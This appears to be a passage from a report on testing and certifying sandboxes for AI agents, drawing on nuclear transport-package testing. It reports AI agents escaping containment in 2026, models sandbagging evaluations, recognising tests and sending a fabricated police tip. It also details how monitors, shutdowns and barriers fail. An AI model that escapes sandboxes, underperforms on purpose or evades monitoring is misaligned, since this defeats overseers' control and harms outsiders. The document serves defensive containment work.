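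Harmless substitutes are also harder to find for sandbox tests. A tester can replace caesium powder with something inert of similar weight because the radioactivity has almost nothing to do with whether the steel breaks. In a sandbox, the strain comes from what the model inside does. A weak model would be safe but would test the sandbox very little, and a very capable one would bring the danger into the test. Human attackers and scripted programs avoid this problem, but they can only test the sandbox against what people can do.

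### Exact copies and cheap repetition

An AI system can be matched to its tested copy more closely than a nuclear waste cask can be matched to its test specimen. Nuclear Engineering International describes certification drop tests that used a scaled replica of a loaded cask. Reviewers have to accept that the replica breaks in the same way as the full-size cask, and that the factory's welds are as good as the specimen's. Software copies can match bit for bit, and a digest will show whether they do.

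Testers can also break a sandbox a thousand times and restore a clean copy after each attempt. They can change a single setting and run everything again, or restart from the middle of a run, as Anthropic's researchers did when they edited the evidence that Mythos 5 saw. Testers can't return a burned cask to its state before the fire and try a different seal. If regulators could repeat package tests this easily, they would probably require far more than one accident sequence.

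An exact copy guarantees the same starting point, but agents still vary from run to run. Repeating a test can therefore estimate how often something happens, but it cannot show that a rare event will never happen.

Copying also spreads mistakes, because a bad setting is present in every sandbox made from the same image, whereas a bad weld may endanger only one cask. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer which of its runs had used it. For a supplier such as Irregular, the answer would matter to several developers.

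The sandbox's digest also guarantees sameness only for copied material. A live website or a model that runs on its developer's servers can change without changing the digest.

### Leaks and accident records

The NRC's review guidance for package designs includes leakage-rate tests for Type B packages. Such a test can be sensitive because an instrument can detect gas that escapes past a seal. Network traffic is in one way even easier to measure, because a gateway can record every connection attempted through it, so a count of zero means there were none. But the count can also be zero when something has leaked through a channel that nobody is monitoring.

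The harm from a digital leak isn't proportional to its size. A thousandth of a package's caesium does far less damage than all of it, but a stolen password of a few bytes may be worth more to an attacker than a terabyte of test records. A weekly limit on the amount leaked therefore makes little sense for a sandbox, and testers will usually have to count events instead. The American guidance suggests planting canaries in the environment, which raise an alarm when an agent uses access it should not have. They work a little like a tracer gas, except that an agent may recognise a canary and leave it alone.

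Accident records are the weakest part of the comparison. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) sets out an audit of incidents and evaluations dated between January 2025 and September 2026. The audit checks whether each published account records the quantities needed to estimate a hazard, and it requires a primary source for every incident. This is worth checking because calculating a rate requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, such as the number of runs or hours in which a failure could have happened.

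In its first review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs ended in unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. This rate would be a poor guide to the next evaluation because it combines several models and tasks, and the search that produced it missed some runs. Siddik notes that Anthropic warns in its report against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison.

A better incident record would still go out of date, because developers change the AI systems being contained every few months. Transport engineers can combine decades of accident data because lorries crash today much as they did in the 1980s. If an incident in 2026 shows that a particular fault is possible, evaluators have enough reason to test for it, but they can't use that incident to predict how often the next generation of agents will exploit the fault.

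### Certifying the enclosure or the behaviour

A certificate could state that certain effects will stay inside the enclosure, or that the system inside will not try to cause them. Transport regulators have never had to choose between these claims, because radioactive material such as caesium doesn't make decisions. The National Academies report that package makers like to say "safety is built into the package". For AI, the two claims need different evidence, and the facts that make package tests informative hold much better for the claim about the enclosure than for the claim about the system inside.

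| What package tests rely on | If the claim is about the enclosure | If the claim is about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A load that does not adapt | False, but testers can assume that agents already control the inner machines | False, and the system may adapt to the test itself |
| Severe loads cover milder ones | True for a barrier that does not depend on the ones given away | No known ordering of situations from harmless to tempting |
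| Inert, measurable contents | Less important if the claim assumes a powerful attacker | The contents are the object under test |
| Matching specimens | True for a recorded configuration | True for a fixed model, though its actions vary |
| Measurable leaks | True for the channels under observation | A concealed aim may leave no trace |
| Accident records | Few, but a fault found once is worth testing for | A new model has none |

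Someone certifying the enclosure can make up for several of the missing premises by assuming a stronger attacker, but someone certifying behaviour has no comparable option, because assuming that the system will behave badly would contradict the certificate.

### What behavioural tests can show

Behavioural tests are still worth running, and Kaur's paper is useful because it says how much a clean result is worth. It starts from three requirements. Testers need enough trials to detect the harm, their test conditions must represent the conditions of use, and success must carry over to cases they did not try. The first requirement has a formula. Suppose a test procedure has a probability q₁ of provoking harm from an unsafe system and q₀ of provoking it from an acceptable one. After n independent clean results, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by:

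Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur describes a procedure that would provoke 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean result multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. Another procedure also provokes 90% of unsafe systems, but 85% of acceptable ones. Each clean result then divides the odds by only 1.5, and five together divide them by about 7.6, which is less than a single clean result from the first procedure. If the two probabilities are equal, a clean result does not change the odds.

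A developer who reports only how often its attacks succeed therefore gives a certifier only half of what it needs. To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous property. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. For escape attempts, the control would be a model that reliably tries to escape, which would itself need a good sandbox.

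Independence of the trials matters just as much. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Kaur sees some value in these tests. Most of the test suites in the paper are large enough to support a useful claim about harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts. But no feasible number of passive tests would be enough for sufficiently rare harms, and a containment certificate mostly concerns rare, catastrophic events.

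Seth and Sankarapu (2026) similarly argue, in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, that a test can show that a system has a capability but can't show that it has no hidden aim. A system that conceals an aim during testing leaves the same record as a system that never had it. In Kaur's notation, q₁ and q₀ are then equal, and more testing doesn't help. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the evidence that laws assume and the evidence that independent checkers can obtain.

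Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, detected 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom have. Seth and Sankarapu also say that the wider field of model interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap, and they accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims with moderate consequences.

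#### Models that recognise tests

Concealment matters more if models can tell when someone is testing them, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes can. According to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model states that the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection in adversarial settings. If a model that suspects a test adopts one policy for the whole evaluation, every run reflects that one decision. Kaur argues that this limits how much all the runs together can reveal, so the thousandth clean run may add almost nothing.

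However, a model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats internal signs of recognition as evidence of how a model represents its situation, and asks auditors to measure separately whether its behaviour differs between settings. Recognition can also make a model look either better or worse than it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's later experiment, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the test may have overstated how harmfully they would act in other settings.

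Disguising tests better helps to some extent. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work, which avoids building a whole artificial situation around the request. It uses six scenarios that resemble interruptions in real deployments, covers seven models, and assesses how recognisable its tests are. But test scenarios can enter the training data for later models, which may then recognise a disguise that works now.

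A behavioural result from one deployment also may not hold in another. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents under different rules, proposes to certify a deployment only after testers have run its procedure in that deployment's setting, and to repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the rules. Under this proposal, testers can reuse the procedure but not the old numbers. By contrast, a cask's drop-test result remains valid for thousands of journeys with different drivers.

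Certifiers should probably use behavioural evidence only to strengthen a sandbox, not to relax it. If a model tries to escape during a test, they have good reason to strengthen its enclosure. A test with no escape attempt gives them some information about that test, but not enough to justify removing a barrier.

### Properties that a boundary can enforce

Some properties don't depend on what the system intends, which is a good answer to this pessimism. Lu's outer boundary relies on such properties, and Lu also wants controls to stay effective when an agent knows about the monitor and tries to evade it.

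Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn this idea into something a computer can check. They compare it with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity if active control is lost. The rods work whatever has gone wrong elsewhere. Their method applies to the software that stands between a model and its tools, and has four steps:

1. List every kind of action the model can request through that software.
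2. Write a policy that says which effects are allowed, for example that the software may read files only from one folder.
3. Treat the model as a black box that might request any action on the list at any moment and in any order.
4. Prove that the software produces only allowed effects, whatever the black box requests.

The policy is a statement about each step, Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state of the software before the step, a is the action the model requests, e is the effect the software produces, and s′ is the state of the software afterwards. When the software refuses a request, e is "no effect".

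The proof uses a simplified model of the software, in which it is easier to show that Π always holds. It then shows that the detailed design starts in a state that matches the model, and that each of its steps matches a step the model allows. The match therefore holds for a run of any length. Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, verifies the argument.

This is much stronger evidence than a drop test provides, because it covers every sequence of requests, including those no tester would think of, and doesn't depend on how intelligent the model is. A far more capable future model could still only choose from the same list.

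In a small demonstration, Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with a list of four actions. The policy confined file reading to one workspace, restricted the agent to approved tools and limited the number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for a framework with dozens of actions and more complicated rules.

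#### What the proof assumes

The proof's main assumption, called effect exclusivity, is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked software. A flaw in the operating system, a fault in the hardware or a direct network connection would get around the proof without contradicting it. The proof also does not cover side channels, timing or the content of what an agent writes, so a manipulative message to a stranger complies with the policy if the policy allows messages.

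Some parts also have to be trusted without proof, including the policy, the description that links the simplified model to the real one, the proof checker, the compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the model's requests to the checked software.

The 2026 incidents show how much depends on these assumptions. A proof that OpenAI's agents could contact nothing directly except the package server might have been correct, and the agents would still have got out. In Irregular's environments, the open connection would have made effect exclusivity false. UK AISI had permitted internet access, so a proof would have confirmed that the agents were doing something the rules allowed. Writing the assumption down might still have helped, because somebody would have had to look for other ways out.

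Hacking evaluations raise a more basic problem, because the agent needs to run almost any command. Moon and Varshney concede that the guarantee fails if the list of actions includes a general command line. The proof should instead cover a boundary further out, where very little has to pass. A link that only carries records in one direction would be a sensible candidate.

A valid proof can also prove nothing useful. Moon and Varshney used language models to write their specifications. In one experiment, the policy template had no suitable place for one of the program's effects, and a version of the tool with access to the program's code left the relevant field empty. The rule about that field was then true in every case because it forbade nothing. The specification still passed all three of their automatic quality checks.

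*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a similar weakness from deliberate attacks on a different proof-checking system. All five forged proofs failed, but all seven tests with no real content passed until the developers added a check for empty tests. A backdoor that the specification permits is harder to catch, because only a review of the specification would reveal it. A certifier who receives a machine-checked proof should therefore spend most of the available time on the policy and the assumptions, since the computer has already checked the logic and is better at that than a human reviewer.

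### Flaws that no test revealed

The more serious objection to certifying an enclosure is that a stronger system may find a flaw that no test revealed. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the company behind the package software knew about the vulnerability that let the agents out in July. If an honest certifier had approved that sandbox the day before, the certificate would have been wrong, and perhaps nobody would have been to blame.

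Packages and sandboxes can both have hidden defects, but a more capable model is more likely to find those in its sandbox, while the fire a package must withstand doesn't improve in this way. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, UK AISI's container benchmark, larger models and bigger computing budgets generally led to more escapes. The newest model may also be better at finding flaws than any tool testers used to check its sandbox.

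AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security, and that robust containment will probably take years. This forecast comes from people who want AI development to slow down, but the July escape is consistent with it. Defenders can also use capable models to search for flaws, which helps most if they search before the new model goes into the sandbox and can fix what they find without introducing new flaws.

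The objection is much weaker when isolation depends on a missing cable than when it depends on complicated software. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that stricter isolation might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug directly into the network, instead of testing through the cloud. That would be slow and expensive, but an inspector could check the isolation by looking instead of relying on a claim about software.

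A certificate for the complicated barriers could accurately state only that the design resisted named kinds of attack by testers of a given ability on a given date. That is less assurance than a package certificate provides. A sandbox can become unsafe overnight if someone discovers an existing flaw, whereas a package weakens gradually with age.

### How cars and aircraft handle learned components

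Regulators of cars and aircraft also have to judge systems whose behaviour is partly learned. They generally limit where such a system may operate and ask for evidence that covers those conditions, rather than proof that it will behave well everywhere.

In automated driving, the permitted conditions are called the operational design domain, and can include the type of road, the weather and the maximum speed. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, originally allowed the system to drive at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. Developers test these systems in scenarios such as another car cutting in, and use simulators to run many variations of each. Singh and colleagues caution that simulator results do not show what will happen on a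 real road without separate evidence that they carry over.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes ARP4761A, a guideline for aircraft safety assessment that manufacturers may use when they seek European or American certification. Analysts start by identifying how a function could fail and classifying the severity of the result, and more severe failures require stricter evidence.

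Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance, developers of learned components should define the operating conditions and show that their data covers them. The guidance excludes systems that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A designer can also put a simpler monitor around a learned component to hand control to a conventional backup if the component leaves a safe range, much like an outer boundary.

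Industrial safety standards offer another route, called proven in use, which relies on a good record in earlier operation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses a suggestion in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 to adapt this route for AI by requiring developers to show that the differences between the old and new conditions of use introduce no dangerous faults. The paper treats the adaptation as an open question, describes good performance in unseen conditions as arguably impossible to guarantee, and emphasizes monitoring during operation. The idea looks weaker still for sandboxes, because the new model is usually what lacks a record.

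Stated operating conditions and planned scenarios are worth borrowing for a sandbox certificate. But an agent may look for ways out of those conditions and for gaps in the scenarios, which a lane-keeping system and the drivers around it don't do. It can change its own conditions by finding a password, acquiring a tool or contacting another agent. OpenAI's agents did all three in July, so a certificate that only listed the permitted tools and credentials would have stopped applying partway through the run. The limits on an agent have to be barriers enforced from outside it.

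## Accident scenarios for testing a sandbox

A barrier around an agent is useful only if it still works when something near it goes wrong. An accident scenario is a specified fault or load that testers apply to a sandbox to see whether containment holds, much as package testers drop packages and expose them to fire. No public body is known to have written a set of scenarios for AI sandboxes, but the American and Australian agencies have listed controls that ought to work, and most of these suggest a fault to test.

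### What the official guidance covers

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance that draws on established methods for handling cyber incidents and on NIST's experience testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The table is based on descriptions of the guidance's ten practices in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

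| Stage | Practices | What the agencies advise | A test this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit agents' access, restrict ways for them to persist, build fast means of stopping them, hold drills | Stage a fault without warning the staff on duty |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define each agent's boundary, monitor the model, harness, host and network, place canaries, attack the monitors | Set off every canary and switch off every monitor |
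| Respond | 5–6 | Keep evidence, shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials | Order a stop and search for anything still active |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies and check each containment layer before restarting | Repeat the original fault after the repair |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify affected parties and the government, share lessons | Time how long staff take to reach a named contact at an outside organisation |

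The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Testers need this category because a test program may get past one barrier before another stops it. Containment has held in that case, but a report that recorded only "contained" would omit the failed barrier.

Their definition of the incident itself is less useful for testing. It covers only actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (planted text that hijacks an agent) or a backdoor in the model. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The criticism is fair for containment tests, because a human tester always acts on instructions and the barrier has to hold whether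 or not an action was instructed.

A canary just outside the boundary, such as a password that opens nothing, can reveal an escape that the boundary's own logs did not record. If the canary does not go off, its alarm may be broken. Testers can rule that out by setting off each canary before the run and timing the response.

The agencies advise developers to attack their own monitors too, and to treat any text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. Because a monitor reads whatever the agent writes, the list of components that could fail should include the monitor.

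Practice 7 comes closest to an acceptance test. Before agents run again, staff rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness code, container images and tool settings. They also repair or report any flaw the agents exploited. They confirm that the monitors, logs, outbound allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. They then check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it, and record the risk they have accepted. After an incident in training, the recovery might teach the model something, so the agencies want a procedure that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

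Replaying a past incident is useful but proves little by itself. It shows that one route is now closed, but not what an agent would do when it found that route closed. OpenAI's rebuilt package server would probably have passed a replay of the earlier escape, just as it passed the connection check of 6 July. Agents also behave differently from run to run, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May raised this as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. Testers can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded commands instead of giving the agent the task again.

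The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is mainly for leaders who authorise cyber tests. It focuses on higher-risk tests, in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It does not cover production systems. Its key actions include testing the emergency shutdown, making sure operators can isolate systems, and using the lessons of each incident to improve later tests.

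Another of its key actions is threat modelling, which here means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. This provides test scenarios, especially for access that the agent is supposed to have. The Directorate also defines a testing harness to include workflows as well as controls, monitoring and infrastructure. Because workflows involve people, a test programme that caused only machine failures would leave part of the harness untested.

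### Stopping an agent and checking that it has stopped

Work that an agent has launched, delegated or scheduled may go on after the agent stops. Lu describes a coordinated shutdown to deal with these leftovers and an independent verifier to check that nothing has survived. Together they work roughly like this:

1. During the run, the environment records the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions involved. Agents cannot alter the records.
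2. When a stopping condition arises, a shutdown controller searches the records for all work connected with the agent.
3. The controller disables any task that would start if the agent went quiet. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes it over.
4. The controller stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. This includes any agents that were helping to run the evaluation.
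5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on them, it may have to stop that work too.
6. The verifier looks for running programs, pending tasks and access that still functions. It records what it checked, the evidence and anything unresolved.
7. People decide whether to resume. They need a checked configuration, and they review any saved material that the next run will reuse.

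The third step comes before stopping the agent because stopping it can trigger a task. In Lu's example, a program starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so an operator who only switched the agent off would start it.

Disabling triggers takes time, which staff may not have if the agent is already harming someone. Lu says verification should follow an urgent stop, not delay it, but still wants triggers disabled first. Cutting the outside connection before anything else would probably resolve most of this conflict, because anything the agent had left behind would then start inside a closed network, where staff could dismantle it in order.

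In the sixth step, the verifier needs a source of information that the controller did not use. If both rely on the task records, both will miss a task that was never recorded. The verifier could instead check what each host computer is running, or check the login records of systems the agents could reach. Such a search might have shortened the six days in which OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model.

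Lu notes that if poor records leave staff unable to tell which tasks belong to an agent, they may also have to interrupt unrelated work. That gives them a reason to hesitate before shutting the agent down, so a certifier should check the records even when the shutdown itself works.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer access systems and are doing nothing more. According to the article, agents should obey the order, but the order is worth little if they can still use their tools. For containment, the drill should therefore measure what the agents can still access, whether or not they obey the order.

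Containment also depends on which of an agent's connections staff cut. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one host computer may not contain an agent with several connected services, and they discussed containment based on the agent's permissions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to ensure they can halt agents immediately and, when necessary, cut their communications with the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Without the model, an agent can't plan anything new, but programs it has already started may keep running. A drill should cut each connection separately to see what continues.

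### Who should play the agent

Most of these tests don't need an AI system and can use a probe, a small, harmless program that attempts a known action, such as sending a numbered message to a server outside the boundary. The tester owns that server, so the message reaches nobody else. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advises organisations whose agents contact outsiders to make the activity easy to trace back to the organisation. Probe messages should likewise identify the tester, in case one reaches someone else by mistake.

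Before each test, the tester should send the same message over an ordinary connection and confirm that it arrives. Otherwise a count of zero might only mean that the probe was broken.

Human testers should follow the probes, because people can try another route when one is blocked and can stop when they find something dangerous. They cannot imitate a thousand agents working at once, but probes can generate much of that traffic while the testers search.

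AI testers are harder to justify because the American agencies set the condition that an AI tester's out-of-scope actions must not be able to harm critical systems. If the sandbox being tested also contains the AI tester, no one can be sure of meeting this condition without already knowing that the sandbox works. The condition is also too loose for a certificate, because the small companies and the volunteer software maintainer that agents reached in 2026 might not count as critical.

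Under a stricter rule, a certifier could admit AI testers only after probes and people have failed to get out, and only with a second enclosure around the first. AI testers would still be useful at that stage because only an AI system can show how an agent responds when its task is blocked or a tool fails. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* recommends testing both situations.

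A written scenario should specify what has failed but not how to cause the failure, so that the certifier can publish it without helping an attacker. To test what happens when agents control a shared server, for example, staff can simply give the tester an administrator's password.

### Seven scenarios

No agency has endorsed the scenarios proposed here. Five are based on the classes of fault that appeared in 2026. The exposed credential and mistaken approval scenarios reflect the official advice on access and human oversight, and the American agencies cite the exploitation of human error as an example of a control incident.

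Each scenario starts from the configuration the owner wants certified. Probes replace agents, and tester-owned stand-ins replace outside systems.

| Scenario | Starting state | Fault introduced | Measurement | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong network rule | The gateway allows only the routes on the allowlist | Staff open one other route | Probe messages that reach the receiving server; time to the first alarm | Rules before and after; gateway log; receiving server's log |
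| Exposed credential | Each probe holds only the credentials for its task | Staff leave a marked credential for a stand-in system where a probe can read it | Systems that accept it; time from the order to revoke until the last session closes | Login records from the stand-ins; revocation record |
| Failed shared service | Several sandboxes use the same service | Staff give a tester full control of the service | Connections from it to the outside; messages that pass between sandboxes | Copies of the service before and after; network logs from both sides of it |
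| Monitoring outage | All monitors are working during a run | Staff switch off one monitor, or make it repeat old data | Time until duty staff notice and act; length of the gap in the records | The monitor's log; a separate record of the same period; staff messages |
| Delegated work after a stop | Probes have started, scheduled and handed over harmless tasks | Staff stop the probes | Tasks, schedules and credentials that remain active | Task records; the verifier's findings; output from the tasks |
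| Mistaken operator approval | Normal staffing and procedures | An authorised person approves access beyond the boundary | Probe messages that get out; time until someone reverses the approval | The request; everything the approver saw; the decision and its time |
| Misuse of permitted access | The task needs a particular outside connection | A probe uses that connection for something the task does not need | Share of attempts that the controls block or the monitors flag | List of permitted uses; content of each attempt; the stand-in's log |

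Deciding what result counts as a pass is a separate step, and it will be easier because nearly all of these measurements are counts or times.

Staff should introduce the wrong network rule before one run, to see whether the routine check finds it, and partway through another, after that check has passed. The records should include what SC Media calls a receipt for the evaluation, showing which version ran, under what configuration, who approved it and what changed.

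The exposed-credential scenario tests revocation as well as secrecy. The NCSC counts keys, open sessions and OAuth grants (permissions that let one program act in another's account) as part of an agent's "blast radius", or how far the harm could spread. Cancelling a password may not end a session that was opened with it, so the test has to time revocation until the last session closes. The Mitiga executive points out that the four layers in the American monitoring advice do not include identity, where logins and access tokens would show up. Mitiga sells security services, but the omission matters here because the receiving system's login record is evidence that the agent did not produce itself.

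To test the shared-service scenario, the certifier first has to find the shared services. The SC Media commentary on agent boundaries mentions seven case studies of escapes from programming tools, in which restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside their sandboxes. The certifier's inventory should therefore include programs that read the sandbox's output, such as a scorer or a log viewer, as well as programs that supply its inputs. The NCSC recommends keeping the agents, the supporting infrastructure and the model on separate systems where possible. This should limit what the tester can reach from any one service.

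In the monitoring scenario, a blank screen is easier to notice than one that keeps showing old data. Testers should try both without warning the people on duty, although one supervisor has to know in case a real emergency begins. The American agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, but a certifier can't learn from a written policy whether anyone would stop an expensive run because a display had frozen.

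The shutdown scenario can use four very simple tasks: one that is already running, one due later, one that belongs to a supporting agent, and one that waits for its parent probe to stop responding. Each task only writes the time to a file, so an entry made after the shutdown shows that a task is still running. The verifier also has to look for scheduled tasks, because an agent could schedule one for the following month and the file wouldn't show it until then.

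The approval scenario works only if the bad request is approved, because it tests containment after somebody tired or misinformed says yes. Measuring how often staff refuse such requests is useful, but it doesn't test containment. If a single approval can open the outer boundary, network testing can't make up for that weakness. A second approver helps less than one might expect if both people look at the same wrong diagram. Lu similarly argues that when human or AI supervisors agree about an agent's proposed actions, their agreement does not establish safety, because they may share incorrect information or overlook the same risk. Lu also wants the person who decides to see the possible consequences, the evidence, the uncertainty and any disagreement, so testers should keep a copy of everything that person was shown.

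Misuse of permitted access is the hardest fault to stage because nothing breaks. Since its own incident in July, the UK institute has tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A tester could check the tighter access and the monitoring by sending probes over the permitted connection. Some would fetch a tool that the task needs, and others would do something unrelated, such as message a volunteer. The tester should also count the legitimate requests that the controls refuse, because a control that blocked everything would get a perfect containment score but make the evaluation impossible.

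Messages need their own probes, because a harmful message can look like ordinary traffic. The Mitiga executive cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police and that the message went undetected for 72 days.

Comparing the scenarios with the seven-layer taxonomy that Coder's chief executive described in TechRadar shows that they barely test compute isolation or resource limits. Testers could cover compute isolation by starting with full control of a host computer, as the sample claim for design type A requires. They could cover resource limits by filling the memory and disks, then checking whether the monitors and shutdown controls still work.

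Testers should record blocked attempts as carefully as successful ones. The American agencies include rejected actions and tool calls in the evidence they want developers to preserve, and in a test these show which barrier stopped each attempt. Small omissions can make the other records less useful. Singh and colleagues give the example of a missing calibration file, without which a complete record of a robot's grip may not support a claim about safe contact. In a sandbox test, the missing item might be the offset between the gateway's clock and the receiving server's clock. If they differ by an unknown few minutes, testers can't tell whether the alarm came before or after the leak.

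### A sequence in which faults accumulate

A package goes through the fall and then the fire because the damage accumulates. Faults in a sandbox can also build on one another, as in the following fictional example.

In design type B, agents work in virtual machines and get software from a shared library server. The server may contact only one outside address, a software supplier's. A filter on the server and a rule on the gateway beyond it both enforce this limit. A monitor watches the gateway and passes details of each new task to the records that the shutdown controller uses. If the monitor fails for five minutes, staff must stop the run.

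The testers begin with one fault at a time and restore a clean copy after each test.

| Fault on its own | Result | Why containment held |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule on the gateway | No messages get out | The library server's filter blocks them |
| Tester controls the library server | No messages get out | The gateway rule blocks them |
| Monitor fails for four minutes | Staff repair it within the limit | There is no forbidden traffic to miss |
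| A task waits for a probe to go quiet | The controller disables the task, then stops the probe | The task records are complete |

A certifier who saw only these results might reasonably approve the design. The testers then apply all four faults in one run, without restoring anything between them. From the start of the run, a probe in one of the virtual machines tries to send a message to the testers' receiving server every ten seconds.

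| Minute | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins with the wrong rule on the gateway | The library server's filter still blocks the messages |
| 10 | The monitor fails | Staff start to repair it |
| 11 | The tester takes control of the library server and turns off its filter | Messages begin to get out |
| 12 | The probe starts a second task on the library server, which will send messages if the probe goes quiet for a minute | The task records receive no entry, because the monitor is down |
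| 14 | The monitor returns | The outage lasted less than five minutes, so the run continues |
| 15 | An alarm reports the forbidden traffic | Staff acknowledge it, which silences repeat alarms for 30 minutes |
| 18 | Staff order a stop | The controller shuts down the virtual machines and all recorded tasks, but leaves the library server on for other users |
| 19 | The second task starts sending | Messages get out again, at the same rate |
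| 23 | The verifier consults the task records | It reports that the shutdown is complete |
| 45 | The alarm sounds again | Staff realise that something is still running |
| 47 | Staff disconnect the gateway | The messages stop |

At six messages a minute, the probe sends 42 in the seven minutes before the stop. The second task sends 168 in the 28 minutes before staff disconnect the gateway. The total is 210, and four-fifths of those messages go out after staff order the stop.

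The single-fault tests had shown that the filter and the gateway rule each worked when the other was missing or wrong, but not what would happen if both failed. They also did not reveal that the shutdown depended on the monitor, because the monitor had been working whenever the testers ordered a stop. The alarm's half-hour of silence was harmless until there was a second leak. The five-minute limit on outages seemed cautious but left enough time for a task to start without a record.

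Fixing one weakness would reduce the harm but not restore containment. Suppose the verifier had examined the library server itself at minute 23 and staff had disconnected the gateway two minutes later. The second task would have sent 36 messages instead of 168, but the 42 earlier messages would still have got out. After any repair, the testers should run the whole sequence again, since a change to the verifier or the task records could introduce another dependency.

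Two pairs of faults would have been enough to expose the main weaknesses. The wrong gateway rule and the loss of the library server together let messages out, while the monitoring outage and the waiting task together keep the stop from working. Seven scenarios make 21 pairs, which testers can run on copies of a sandbox with fairly little effort, although pairs that involve duty staff take up real working time. Testers cannot try every sequence, because all seven faults could occur in 5,040 different orders, and the timing could vary within each.

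To choose longer sequences, testers can remove whatever stopped the probe in the last test. In design type B, the filter stopped the probe when the gateway rule was wrong, so in the next test the filter should fail as well.

If testers keep removing barriers, a probe will eventually escape any sandbox. The useful result is which faults the escape required and whether they were likely to occur together. If one careless configuration change could both open the gateway and disable the server's filter, the certifier should count those two faults as one.

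## Deciding what counts as a pass

The accident scenarios produce counts and times, and a certifier has to set acceptance criteria beforehand, meaning the measured results that separate a pass from a fail. The criteria for a sandbox have to concern its barriers and the people who watch them, because a leak limit like the one for packages would make little sense here.

### What to measure

The simplest criterion is that traffic leaves the sandbox only by routes on the allowlist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a strict default for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the access keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation. A tester can count the probe messages that reach a receiving server by a route not on the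 allowlist. The pass mark should be zero, because an agent that finds an open route can use it repeatedly.

Time to detection depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when something reaches an outsider, even a quick response may come too late. It should start when an inner barrier fails, while another still holds. The remaining barrier then has to last long enough for staff to notice and act:

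T(hold) > T(detect) + T(stop)

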